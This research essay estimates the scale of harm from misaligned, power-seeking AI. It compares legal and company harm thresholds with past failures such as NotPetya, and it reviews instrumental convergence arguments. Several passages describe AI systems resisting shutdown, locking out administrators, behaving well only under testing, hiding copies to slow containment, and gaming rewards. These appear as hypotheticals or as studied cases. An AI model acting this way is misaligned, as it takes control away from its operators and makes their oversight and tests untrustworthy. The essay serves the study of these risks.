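# Estimating the scale of harm from misaligned, power-seeking AI

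## What is being estimated

Misaligned, power-seeking AI pursues objectives that the people who built or run it did not intend, and tries to gain or keep resources, access or influence because these help it achieve those objectives. Researchers disagree widely about how much harm such systems could do. *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the philosophical debate by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, describes a small group of pessimists who expect human extinction by default, other theorists who think catastrophe unlikely but worth studying, and sceptics who doubt that the risk is even that high. Some of this disagreement is about probabilities, and some arises because people use "catastrophe" for outcomes as different as a billion-dollar cyberattack and human extinction, so an estimate for one is of little use in judging the other.

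### Misaligned systems and the pursuit of power

An AI system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI, developers do not specify how a system should do a task. They have it attempt the task, score the result with a reward signal, and adjust the system to score better. The reward may not match what the developers want. Bales and colleagues describe a system that was meant to win a boat-racing video game but was rewarded for in-game points. It steered in circles and kept collecting points. Even with a sound reward, a system can learn a habit that makes no sense in other settings. Another system learned to gather shields in a game with monsters, and kept gathering them when there were no monsters.

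A boat going in circles does little harm. The worry about large-scale harm starts with systems that have goals for which power is useful. In an example from the same review, a system with the goal of proving theorems could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers, so it has a reason to acquire money even though money is not part of its goal. The general claim, which philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis, is that certain subgoals, including acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. Some critics accept the thesis for certain subgoals and reject it for others.

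*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) defines the risk precisely enough to estimate it. Its argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It need not match humans at everything, and it may consist of many smaller systems working together. A system does agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith counts any system that behaves enough like a planner for people to predict it as one, whatever its inner mechanics. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, qualifies, but a thermostat does not, nor does a language model that merely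 writes out a business plan on request.

To have strategic awareness, a system must plan with a model of the world that represents, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and their surroundings. Such a system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the game of Go.

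Carlsmith deliberately defined APS systems broadly enough to include some that might pose little threat, alone or even together, so the number of APS systems would be a poor measure of danger. He wanted to isolate the harm done by power-seeking systems that work against the people trying to stop them. By contrast, a passive failure is a malfunction that does damage without such resistance. Nuclear contamination, he observes, is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to avoid the cleanup.

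### Three outcomes

Economic damage, the most familiar outcome, includes ruined property, lost output and the cost of repairs. Permanent disempowerment means that almost all humans permanently lose the ability to determine humanity's future, whether or not they survive. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically and lastingly reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

Carlsmith treats high-impact power-seeking, human disempowerment and existential catastrophe as successive steps in a six-step argument and gives each step its own probability. In the fourth step, some APS systems already in use seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, for which he suggests a threshold of more than $1 trillion in damage. In the fifth, this power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity. The sixth step is that this disempowerment would be an existential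 catastrophe. A reader can accept one of these steps and reject the next.

In a first hypothetical case, an AI agent that manages servers for a payments network locks out the administrators because they were about to interrupt its task. Payments stop for ten days, businesses lose $40 billion, and engineers then rebuild the network from backups. For those ten days there is a loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system. Definitions differ on whether control can be regained. Here the engineers do regain it, and the remaining harm is economic. That would still be true if the outage cost $2 trillion, which is above Carlsmith's trillion-dollar mark, because people would still be able to decide what to do next.

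Suppose that AI systems run every government, factory and army. People live long and comfortable lives, but they can never again change anything by voting, striking or passing laws. Output may be higher than before, so the economic damage could be zero or negative, and nobody has been killed. Humans have still been completely and permanently disempowered, but it is debatable whether this is also an existential catastrophe. One argument that it is: people can no longer correct any mistake, and their comfort lasts only as long as the systems' objectives happen to include it. Against this, if the future goes well by most standards, the loss of human control may have removed little of its value. Carlsmith does not assume that humans ought always to keep power, but he wants to avoid disempowerment imposed by systems that people have lost control of. Bales and colleagues count threats to human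 autonomy as catastrophic, alongside threats to human existence and potential, so under their definition the loss of autonomy alone makes this world catastrophic.

Extinction meets all three descriptions, though the economic one fits it badly. An economic estimate could include the value of everything people own, but it would leave out the people themselves and everyone who might have lived after them.

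The cases show that financial damage and disempowerment can't be placed on a single scale. Humans can remain in charge after very large damage, or lose control of everything without any measured financial damage. An estimate can therefore be interpreted only if it specifies which outcome it covers.

### Probability, size and unit

Risk analysts usually combine the possible losses into an expected loss, which is the size of each possible loss times its probability, summed over all possible losses:

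E[L] = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Each L is a possible loss and each p is the probability of that loss; the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a company runs a fleet of AI agents for a year, with a 90% chance of no loss, a 9% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 1% chance of a $100 billion loss. The expected loss is (0.90 × $0) + (0.09 × $1 billion) + (0.01 × $100 billion), or $1.09 billion.

The $1.09 billion figure is an average over possible outcomes, and no single year in this example would produce that loss. The $100 billion loss has only a 1% probability but accounts for about 92% of the average. A distribution has a heavy tail when rare, very large losses make up much or all of its average. In this example, 99 years out of 100 would pass without the $100 billion loss, and observing those years would teach us almost nothing about it.

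The probability of a loss and its size are separate estimates, and different evidence bears on each. The largest loss, $100 billion with a 1% chance, contributes $1 billion to the expected loss. That contribution would fall to $0.5 billion if better monitoring halved the chance, or if better backups halved the size. A study of how often agents evade their operators could support the first change, while the second would need a study of how far the damage spreads before repair. Someone who knows only the expected loss can't tell which of these the analyst has studied, or whether an insurer with $60 billion in reserve would survive the worst year. The insurer could cover a $50 billion loss, but a $100 billion loss would bankrupt it.

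The formula also requires every loss to be in the same unit. Economists can convert deaths to dollars using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of that cut. If people would pay $100 each to reduce their risk by one in 100,000, the value is $10 million. Economists can then add a fatal accident to a costly outage, but only by treating deaths and financial losses as interchangeable. Many people would consider a disaster with 2,000 deaths worse than an outage with $40 billion in damage, even though the deaths come to only $20 billion at this rate.

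Control over the future is harder to value in dollars because it has no market price, and most of the people a permanent loss would affect are not yet alive to say what they would pay to prevent it. An analyst who measures only dollars and deaths will record no harm in a world where people are comfortable but powerless. To avoid implicitly valuing control at zero, the analyst can either assign it a value and defend that value, or report disempowerment separately and state that the total excludes it.

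### Where laws and companies draw the line

Rules about catastrophic harm need a threshold, so legislators and AI companies have had to choose their own units and numbers. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the act in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to property losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evading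 its developer's or user's control.

The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100 people, with the same $1 billion. Legislators could halve the number of people and keep the dollar figure because the threshold marks where legal duties start and is not an estimate of how much harm a model could do. Some duties apply even without casualties. For example, developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

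New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the act with California's law, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both laws let large developers set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk but require them to publish how they do so, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

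OpenAI set a much higher bar in its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023), used the same dollar range but expressly included existential risk, which the 2025 definition does not. The 2025 version also covers the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources, which comes closest to power-seeking as Carlsmith describes it. OpenAI treated this ability as a subject for further research and did not yet place it among the capabilities it tracks most closely.

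In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. It sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from one incident, and says that the older policy, the Preparedness Framework, may define catastrophic risk differently. The older policy's dollar threshold is more than a hundred times higher, but it may change because OpenAI is rewriting that policy, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

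| Threshold | People | Money | What counts towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | A single incident |
| Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI) | More than 50 killed | $1 billion in property | A single incident |
| Preparedness Framework (OpenAI) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | No single-incident condition |
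| High-impact power-seeking (Carlsmith) | No figure | More than $1 trillion, in 2021 dollars | All the systems together |

Dividing the money column by the people column gives $20 million for each person killed or injured in California's figures, and roughly $100 million in the Preparedness Framework's. Neither the legislature nor OpenAI presents this as the price of a life. With ratios this high, an event may cross a threshold on deaths long before it would on financial damage.

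Carlsmith's $1 trillion is a thousand times California's figure and perhaps two to five times OpenAI's "hundreds of billions". He offers it as a loose example of what "high-impact" might mean, and he counts the damage from all power-seeking systems together. This matters when comparing his figure with the law, because a hundred thousand incidents of $10 million each would add up to $1 trillion without any of them coming near California's property threshold. The next step in his argument, permanent disempowerment, depends on who holds power and is not measured in dollars.

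## What ordinary machine failures cost

Regulators, insurers and companies have put figures on the damage from many machine failures that involved no power-seeking. These cases provide a baseline for AI by showing how much damage passive failures have done, how long it lasted and what ended it. They are also relevant to Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, because ordinary failures may be able to reach it too.

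### Failures at one company or site

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroker Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million through a botched software update. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the router that split Knight's customer orders into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped this function once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function.

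In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the old function's on-switch. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When trading opened, orders that reached the eighth server switched on the old function, which kept buying and selling with no counter to stop it. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

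The router had no automatic halt. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but staff did not usually read messages of that type. During the 45 minutes, staff misdiagnosed the fault and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made things worse by switching on the old function there as well. The router did not obstruct them, and the trading ended when Knight stopped sending orders.

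The $460 million is Knight's own trading loss, which differs from the cost to society. The SEC found that the fault gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones, so part of Knight's loss was someone else's gain. The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner crashed twice, in October 2018 and March 2019, before regulators worldwide grounded it. Carlsmith, who misdates the crashes to 2017, cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs, with tens of billions more in cancelled orders. He uses these sums to show what a safety failure can cost the company responsible, so they don't measure the value of the lives lost. The cancelled orders are a cost of people reacting to the danger, and a quick, firm reaction can raise the total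 while preventing further deaths.

The largest figure here for a single accident is about $770 billion in 2021 dollars, for the reactor explosion at Chernobyl in 1986. Carlsmith gives it in a footnote as a reference point, with no method. The method matters a great deal because contamination lasts for decades, and the total depends on how many years of illness an analyst includes and what price they put on land that nobody can farm. If the figure is even roughly right, the cost of one passive failure reached about three-quarters of $1 trillion.

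### One fault in many places

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed Windows computers around the world. Gorelick (2024) reported that the disruption lasted for days, grounding planes and closing businesses. The usual cost estimate, $5.4 billion, comes from Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Parametrix calculated the figure with its own loss model rather than by adding up reported losses, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells insurance against such outages.

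The model covers only the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and leaves out Microsoft. The outage disrupted 124 of the remaining 499 companies, which lost an average of about $44 million each. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains that these losses consist of lost revenue and extra expenses, with healthcare companies losing the most at $1.94 billion. Parametrix did not count smaller companies, firms outside the United States or the knock-on losses of businesses that depended on the 124. The true total is therefore higher, but this estimate does not show how much higher.

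Parametrix also monitors more than 6,000 technology companies. On a normal workday, about 300 of them, or 5%, report a service interruption. On the day of the CrowdStrike outage 700 did, and a larger share than usual called the interruption critical. By the following Monday the number was back to 292. Some earlier outages had disrupted more than 1,000 of these companies. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted fewer because the fault hit Windows, and technology firms mostly run Linux on their cloud machines, but it disrupted every airline in the Fortune 500.

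CrowdStrike delivered the faulty code directly to each affected computer, so it did not have to spread from one to the next. The damage was wide because so many organisations had bought the same product for the same operating system, but it was limited to some extent because computers without the product could not receive the fault. Parametrix points out the irony that companies had linked their risks by installing software meant to protect them.

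### Spread without an agent

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to some of the world's largest companies, destroying data as it went. Its makers had combined two hacking tools (Columbia SIPA, 2022). EternalBlue, which hackers had stolen from the US National Security Agency, exploited a flaw in Windows. Mimikatz, which a French researcher had written in 2011, collected passwords from infected computers. EternalBlue could get the malware into a computer that still had the flaw, and the malware could then use passwords found there to enter neighbouring computers without the flaw. According to Elgan (2024), nobody had to click on anything.

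Malware can spread this way without planning. Suppose each infected computer infects three others before anyone disconnects it. The tenth generation is then 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 computers. If staff now cut enough connections that each infected computer infects an average of only 0.5 others, the following generations shrink to about 30,000, 15,000 and 7,000, and the outbreak dies out. The malware keeps trying the methods its makers gave it, and it cannot work out why infections are falling and choose another route.

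Cleaning up still took a long time. The pharmaceutical company Merck had about 40,000 infected computers and needed months to recover, Elgan writes. The shipping company Maersk spent up to $300 million replacing tens of thousands of computers and servers, Fortune (2018) reported. Some systems at the delivery company FedEx were still affected in September, according to CSHub's *NotPetya Costs Merck, FedEx, Maersk $800M*.

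NotPetya fits awkwardly in a list of ordinary failures because people launched it on purpose, although the malware itself had no intent. The British and American governments attributed it to Russia, which denied responsibility. But much of the damage fell on companies that were probably not the intended targets. *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021), a post on the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics blog, describes the spread beyond the original target as inadvertent. Carlsmith writes that computer viruses and pathogens are a closer analogy to the AI systems that worry him than nuclear contamination is, but that they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. NotPetya therefore shows that a harm can cross borders and grow quickly without being an example of power-seeking.

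The damage also spread from the infected firms to their customers. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023) found in *Pirates without borders* that this amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold, with the worst losses among customers that had few alternative suppliers. Counting only the infected firms' losses would miss most of the damage. The same multiplier may not fit the CrowdStrike outage, which was shorter, but applying it to Parametrix's estimate gives only about $22 billion, or roughly 2% of $1 trillion.

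The usual total for NotPetya's damage, $10 billion, comes from the White House and is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. By the end of 2017 the security firm Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion among companies that had reported losses, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*. Companies then revised their figures upwards. FedEx first disclosed $300 million, and the insurance data company Verisk later put the effect on FedEx at about $1 billion. A list of six of the biggest victims on the magazine site Zinio adds up to less than $2.3 billion, so most of the $10 billion would have to come from losses outside that list.

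Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, collected 93 published estimates for 24 cyber catastrophes between 1998 and 2025, including only attacks with many victims and losses above $800 million in 2025 dollars. He considers the White House figure the most credible one for NotPetya, and admits that a rival figure of $8 billion began as his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop. For ten of the 24 events he found only one estimate or several identical ones, and many of his sources were popular articles listing the worst computer viruses. In his data, nine other attacks cost at least as much as NotPetya, which Crosignani and his co-authors call the most damaging cyberattack in history, but the evidence is so thin that the ranking could easily change.

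### Small losses that add up

Road crashes are far better documented. In a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Blincoe, Wang and colleagues estimated that motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2019 had an economic cost of $340 billion. This covers medical care, lost productivity, property damage, legal costs, emergency services, insurance administration and traffic congestion, and allows for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The crashes killed 36,500 people, injured 4.5 million and damaged 23 million vehicles. Adding a value for lost quality of life brings the total to $1.37 trillion, as Claims Journal (2023) reported. About three-quarters of that total is therefore a value placed on death and injury, which an estimate of economic damage alone would leave out.

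Drivers cause many crashes, and distraction alone accounted for $98 billion, so neither figure measures the cost of faulty machinery. But both show how much a very large number of contained failures can add up to. The economic cost is about $15,000 per damaged vehicle, and emergency services handle each crash with little effect on the next town. At the 2019 rate, the economic cost passes $1 trillion in three years, and the total including quality of life does so in under nine months.

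These losses are also steady. Safe Home Alabama's *Economic and Societal Impact of Crashes 2010* summarises the same kind of estimate for 2010, which came to $242 billion. In both years the cost was 1.6% of US economic output. One reason is that most crashes are largely independent of one another. If n incidents are independent and the cost of each has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of σ, their total has a standard deviation of σ√n. For example, 100,000 independent incidents that cost $10 million on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, have an expected total of $1 trillion. The standard deviation of that total is $20 million × √100,000, or about $6.3 billion, so an insurer could predict it to within a few per cent.

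If all 100,000 incidents instead shared one cause, such as a software fault, a year would bring either no loss or the whole trillion. Automated cars could make road risk somewhat more like this. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber suspended its tests. That failure was contained, like other fatal crashes, but thousands of cars running the same software could make the same mistake in the same week. Carlsmith expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, since few people would use them otherwise. This commercial pressure works best on faults that occur often enough for buyers to notice.

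Ordinary mistakes by many AI agents could add up to $1 trillion in losses, so a total that large would not by itself show power-seeking. Carlsmith's fourth step requires both that much damage and power-seeking as its cause. To establish the cause, investigators would have to check individual cases for systems that had taken access nobody gave them or kept running after people tried to stop them. Looking only at losses could also miss power-seeking, because a system that quietly collected passwords might cause no measurable loss for a long time.

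### Rates, repairs and ceilings

| Failure | Estimated loss | How long the harm ran | What ended or limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Over $460 million (SEC) | 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion, Fortune 500 only (Parametrix) | Days | CrowdStrike withdrew the update; staff repaired computers |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion (White House, cited by Johansmeyer) | Up to months | Companies isolated and replaced computers |
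| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | About $20 billion in direct costs (cited by Carlsmith) | Under five months between crashes | Regulators grounded the aircraft |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About $770 billion (cited by Carlsmith) | Decades | Evacuation and containment; contamination remains |

This record is most useful for estimating frequent failures. Parametrix's daily counts give a failure rate for technology services, and the road figures give both a rate and an average cost. A company planning to hand routine work to AI agents could start from numbers like these, then adjust for how often the agents make mistakes and how quickly staff catch them.

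Repair times are also useful, although they vary enormously. Software faults that people could switch off centrally did their damage in minutes or days. Recovery took months when people had to replace equipment, and it takes far longer when land is contaminated. How fast a failure starts is a poor guide to how long it lasts, as NotPetya shows.

Each system's reach limited the loss it caused. Knight's router could trade only with Knight's money and market access. CrowdStrike's update could reach only its customers, and NotPetya could infect only computers it had a way into. Carlsmith makes the general point that systems that do not seek power can do a lot of harm, but the power they already have limits it. An analyst can often estimate the maximum harm in advance by listing what a system can reach, but the estimate is only as good as the list. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account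 where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

The record is much weaker evidence about very large losses. Over 28 years, none of Johansmeyer's 24 events came near $1 trillion. If the chance of a trillion-dollar cyberattack had been 10% every year, the probability of seeing none in that time would have been 0.9²⁸, or about 5%, so the absence of one is reasonable evidence against an annual chance much above 10%. But it can't distinguish a chance of 1% from one in a million, and the expected loss would be ten thousand times larger at 1%. Even the 10% limit applies to coming years only if future computers and attackers resemble past ones, which is doubtful while AI is changing both.

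The record provides even less evidence about permanent disempowerment. No failure described here took lasting power away from people, but Carlsmith does not expect passive failures to do so, since people can usually notice, contain and correct a fault that does not resist them. He and a sceptic of his argument would both have predicted the same history of crashes, outages and worms, so that history gives little reason to prefer either view.

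## Why harm from power-seeking might not stay bounded

The history of crashes, outages and worms cannot settle whether AI could do far greater harm, so the case for very large losses rests on an argument about how strategic agents would behave. It has four premises:

- Power helps with most goals.
- A capable agent will see this and seek power.
- It will resist people who try to correct it or switch it off.
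- Its means will grow as it succeeds, so each gain makes the next one easier.

If all four claims are true, the harm continues until people, rival systems or physical limits stop it. Philosophers have mostly disputed the claim that capable agents would seek power. Carlsmith, who defends the argument, gives many of the reasons to doubt that they would gain it.

### Passive and adversarial harm

Carlsmith describes an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns. In certain storms, a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them. The failure could be deadly, but engineers can override the system and it won't resist. The system would be power-seeking if it broke into other computers to work out better ways of supplying that one town, or fought the engineers for control of the grid. The harm would then be adversarial, because the system would be working against the people trying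 to stop the damage.

An adversarial system is also harder to test. Unlike an aircraft with a hidden defect, a strategic system might behave better under inspection if passing would get it released into the world, where it could do more to achieve its objectives. Carlsmith argues that once a system is better at deceiving its testers than they are at catching it, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. He thinks computer security is the closest existing parallel, since defenders there also face opponents who adapt.

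Something similar has happened without planning. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms replicated while he studied their evolution. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. The organisms evolved to evade the test without understanding it, but a system with strategic awareness could work out how to do so by reasoning.

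Carlsmith also compares a crashed plane with an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory. The damage from the crash is contained, but the virus can spread quickly and become harder to contain as it does. He thinks power-seeking systems would be more like the virus, because they could copy themselves and use what they gain to gain more. This difference also calls for a higher standard of safety. Engineers learned to build safe planes partly from crashes, but a virus that could kill almost everyone leaves little room for learning from mistakes. He argues that a building that stores such a virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, a standard we don't apply to bridges.

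### A model of growth and containment

A simple model shows how much depends on growth. Its numbers are invented for illustration. An AI system starts by doing $10 million of harm a day. Its capacity for harm grows at a continuous rate g per day, and containment reduces it at a rate c. The net rate is r = g − c, and the total harm after T days, in millions of dollars, is:

H(T) = 10 × (eʳᵀ − 1) / r

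If r is exactly zero, the total is simply 10 × T.

In a passive failure, the capacity for harm does not grow, so g is zero. If harm starts at $10 million a day and containment reduces it by 35% a day, it halves about every two days. The total never exceeds $10 million ÷ 0.35, or about $29 million. If the system instead seeks power and its capacity grows by 45% a day against the same containment, the net growth rate is 10% a day. Daily harm then doubles about once a week, and the total after 90 days is ($10 million ÷ 0.10) × (e⁹ − 1), or about $810 billion.

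| Net daily rate | Total after 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| −35% | $29 million | $29 million | $29 million |
| 0% | $300 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| +5% | $700 million | $3.8 billion | $18 billion |
| +10% | $1.9 billion | $40 billion | $810 billion |

Whether the total has a limit depends only on whether growth outpaces containment. If it does, the size of the loss depends mostly on how long growth outpaces containment, and by how much. Halving the net rate from 10% to 5% cuts the 90-day total by a factor of about 45. The initial harm matters far less. Doubling it to $20 million a day would double the total, as would one more week of growth at 10%.

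A late response therefore greatly increases the total harm. Suppose harm grows at a net 10% a day until people find a response that changes the rate to −35% a day. If they find it on day 30, the eventual total is about $2.5 billion. Each further month of delay multiplies that total by about 20, to $52 billion on day 60 and $1.04 trillion on day 90, which is just over the threshold Carlsmith suggests for high-impact power-seeking.

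Harm can grow without being adversarial, as it did for a while with NotPetya. Unlike that malware, a strategic agent could react to containment, for example by hiding copies of itself to slow the containment or by finding new computers to speed up its own growth. Defenders can adapt too, but containment rates from past software failures are a poor guide to how well people would contain an opponent that was trying to defeat them.

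The formula also counts only financial damage, so it would record nothing while a system quietly gained access and influence.

### Which goals make power useful

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly whatever helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives. He acknowledges that this makes power useful almost by definition, so the question is which concrete things count as power. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who made the instrumental convergence thesis famous, lists survival, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

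A game of hide-and-seek shows how AI agents can develop an interest in resources. OpenAI trained two teams of agents in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. It gave neither team a reward for touching the objects, but both learned to take control of them. The hiders blocked doorways, and then learned to lock away ramps they had no direct use for, because the seekers could use the ramps to get over the walls. The experiment supports only a modest conclusion, because the world was very simple and, as Carlsmith points out, the researchers were not trying to discourage this behaviour and seem to have wanted to see whether it would emerge.

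Useful resources are not necessarily useful without limit, however. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means for an action to promote a goal. On the common view that it means making the goal more likely, he argues that the claim is incomplete until someone says what the alternative is. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

P(G | A) > P(G | B)

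that is, if the goal is more likely after A than after B. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none promotes almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has no option in between. Sharadin suggests that people could prevent such a choice by guaranteeing AI systems a basic income. It would be much more worrying if extreme resources were better than moderate ones for almost any goal, but he says this is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

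The gum example works because the goal is small and soon achieved. Bostrom's example is a system that calculates the digits of pi, which could always use more computers. Sharadin anticipates the reply that a superintelligent system's goals might mostly be open-ended like this. He answers that nobody has given a reason to expect it, and that making this reply means giving up Bostrom's original claim, which was supposed to hold for almost any goal.

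He is right that the claim has changed, but the new one may be enough for the argument. Companies will not choose goals at random, and Carlsmith expects them to want systems that pursue long-term aims such as running factories or managing scientific experiments. A system with a long-term aim has more time to acquire power and benefit from it. It also has more reason to accept a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well until its release. He therefore thinks short-term goals might make systems safer, but he warns that customers would still want long-term work done, and that training on tasks with many steps may produce long-term goals whether or not developers intend it.

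### From useful to pursued

Something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) adds that an agent usually has other values. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law.

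Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as money, would make many goals easier to achieve.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

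Showing that agents would pursue some power does not show that they would pursue extreme power. Most people want a salary, for example, but very few want to rule the world.

In response to a similar point, Carlsmith argues that circumstances explain much of human modesty. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. If a very capable system could get power that easily, it might take power that a human would not bother to seek. Gallow objects that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so assuming that drawbacks shrink with intelligence already assumes something about the agent's desires. The cheque example shows how people respond when power is easy to get, but picking up the cheque harms nobody, and the bank example is about what people refuse to do to others.

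Carlsmith's argument requires less than Thorstad asks him to show. He expects that, by default, an APS system that plans in pursuit of flawed objectives will seek power in unintended ways in at least some physically possible situation, though that situation may never arise. His trillion-dollar step requires only that some of the systems in use encounter such a situation and together do enough damage. This is easier to defend than a claim about most intelligent agents. It also allows that many well-behaved systems may be available to help contain the others.

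#### If goals were random

Bostrom argues that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal, so we can't infer a system's goals from its intelligence. Gallow accepts this for the sake of argument and works out what would follow. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and randomly picks how much she values each way the world might turn out. These values are independent of one another, and their distributions are symmetric around the same average. Sia chooses the action with the highest expected value. In a one-off choice between any two actions, such as seizing a power station and leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either.

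In more complicated choices, he does find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep her own desires unchanged, and lead to more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking.

Gallow shows that a preference for more choices can lead to self-destruction, even though it sounds like power-seeking. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Nearly all the plans open to her start with a round of roulette, because only one plan takes the safe option at once. If her desires are random and she sticks to whichever plan she likes best, she will probably play.

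Gallow's result is a strong objection to the idea that intelligence alone makes a system dangerous, but a weaker one to claims about systems trained for particular work. He considers it fair to think that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have some arbitrary desire. He concludes that researchers need to study what AI systems come to want, if anything.

#### What the theorems prove

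Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the claim about power on a mathematical footing in 2021. They define the power of a state, meaning a situation an agent can be in, by how well the agent could expect to do from there:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The definition subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The paper proves that states with more options have at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards to states. An agent that is shut down can only stay shut down, so most assignments favour avoiding shutdown.

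For example, a machine might be able to either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and settle in whichever it prefers. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown and the two room states in six ways. A patient machine chooses the state with reward 3, which is in the room in four of those ways and is shutdown in the other two. With nine states in the room, 90% of the possible assignments would favour avoiding shutdown.

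Thorstad points out that avoiding shutdown is a long way from disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents that avoid shutdown will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their theorem applies equally to a machine that avoids shutdown in order to save whales.

He also uses an example to argue against the counting. Suppose the designers add Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. With one shutdown state, two room states and 97 Dreamland states, the best state will be in Dreamland in 97% of the orders. If the counting is a good guide to behaviour, designers can remove the threat by offering the machine Dreamland. But if the machine would see that the Dreamland states are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would do, and the argument about shutdown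 fails as well.

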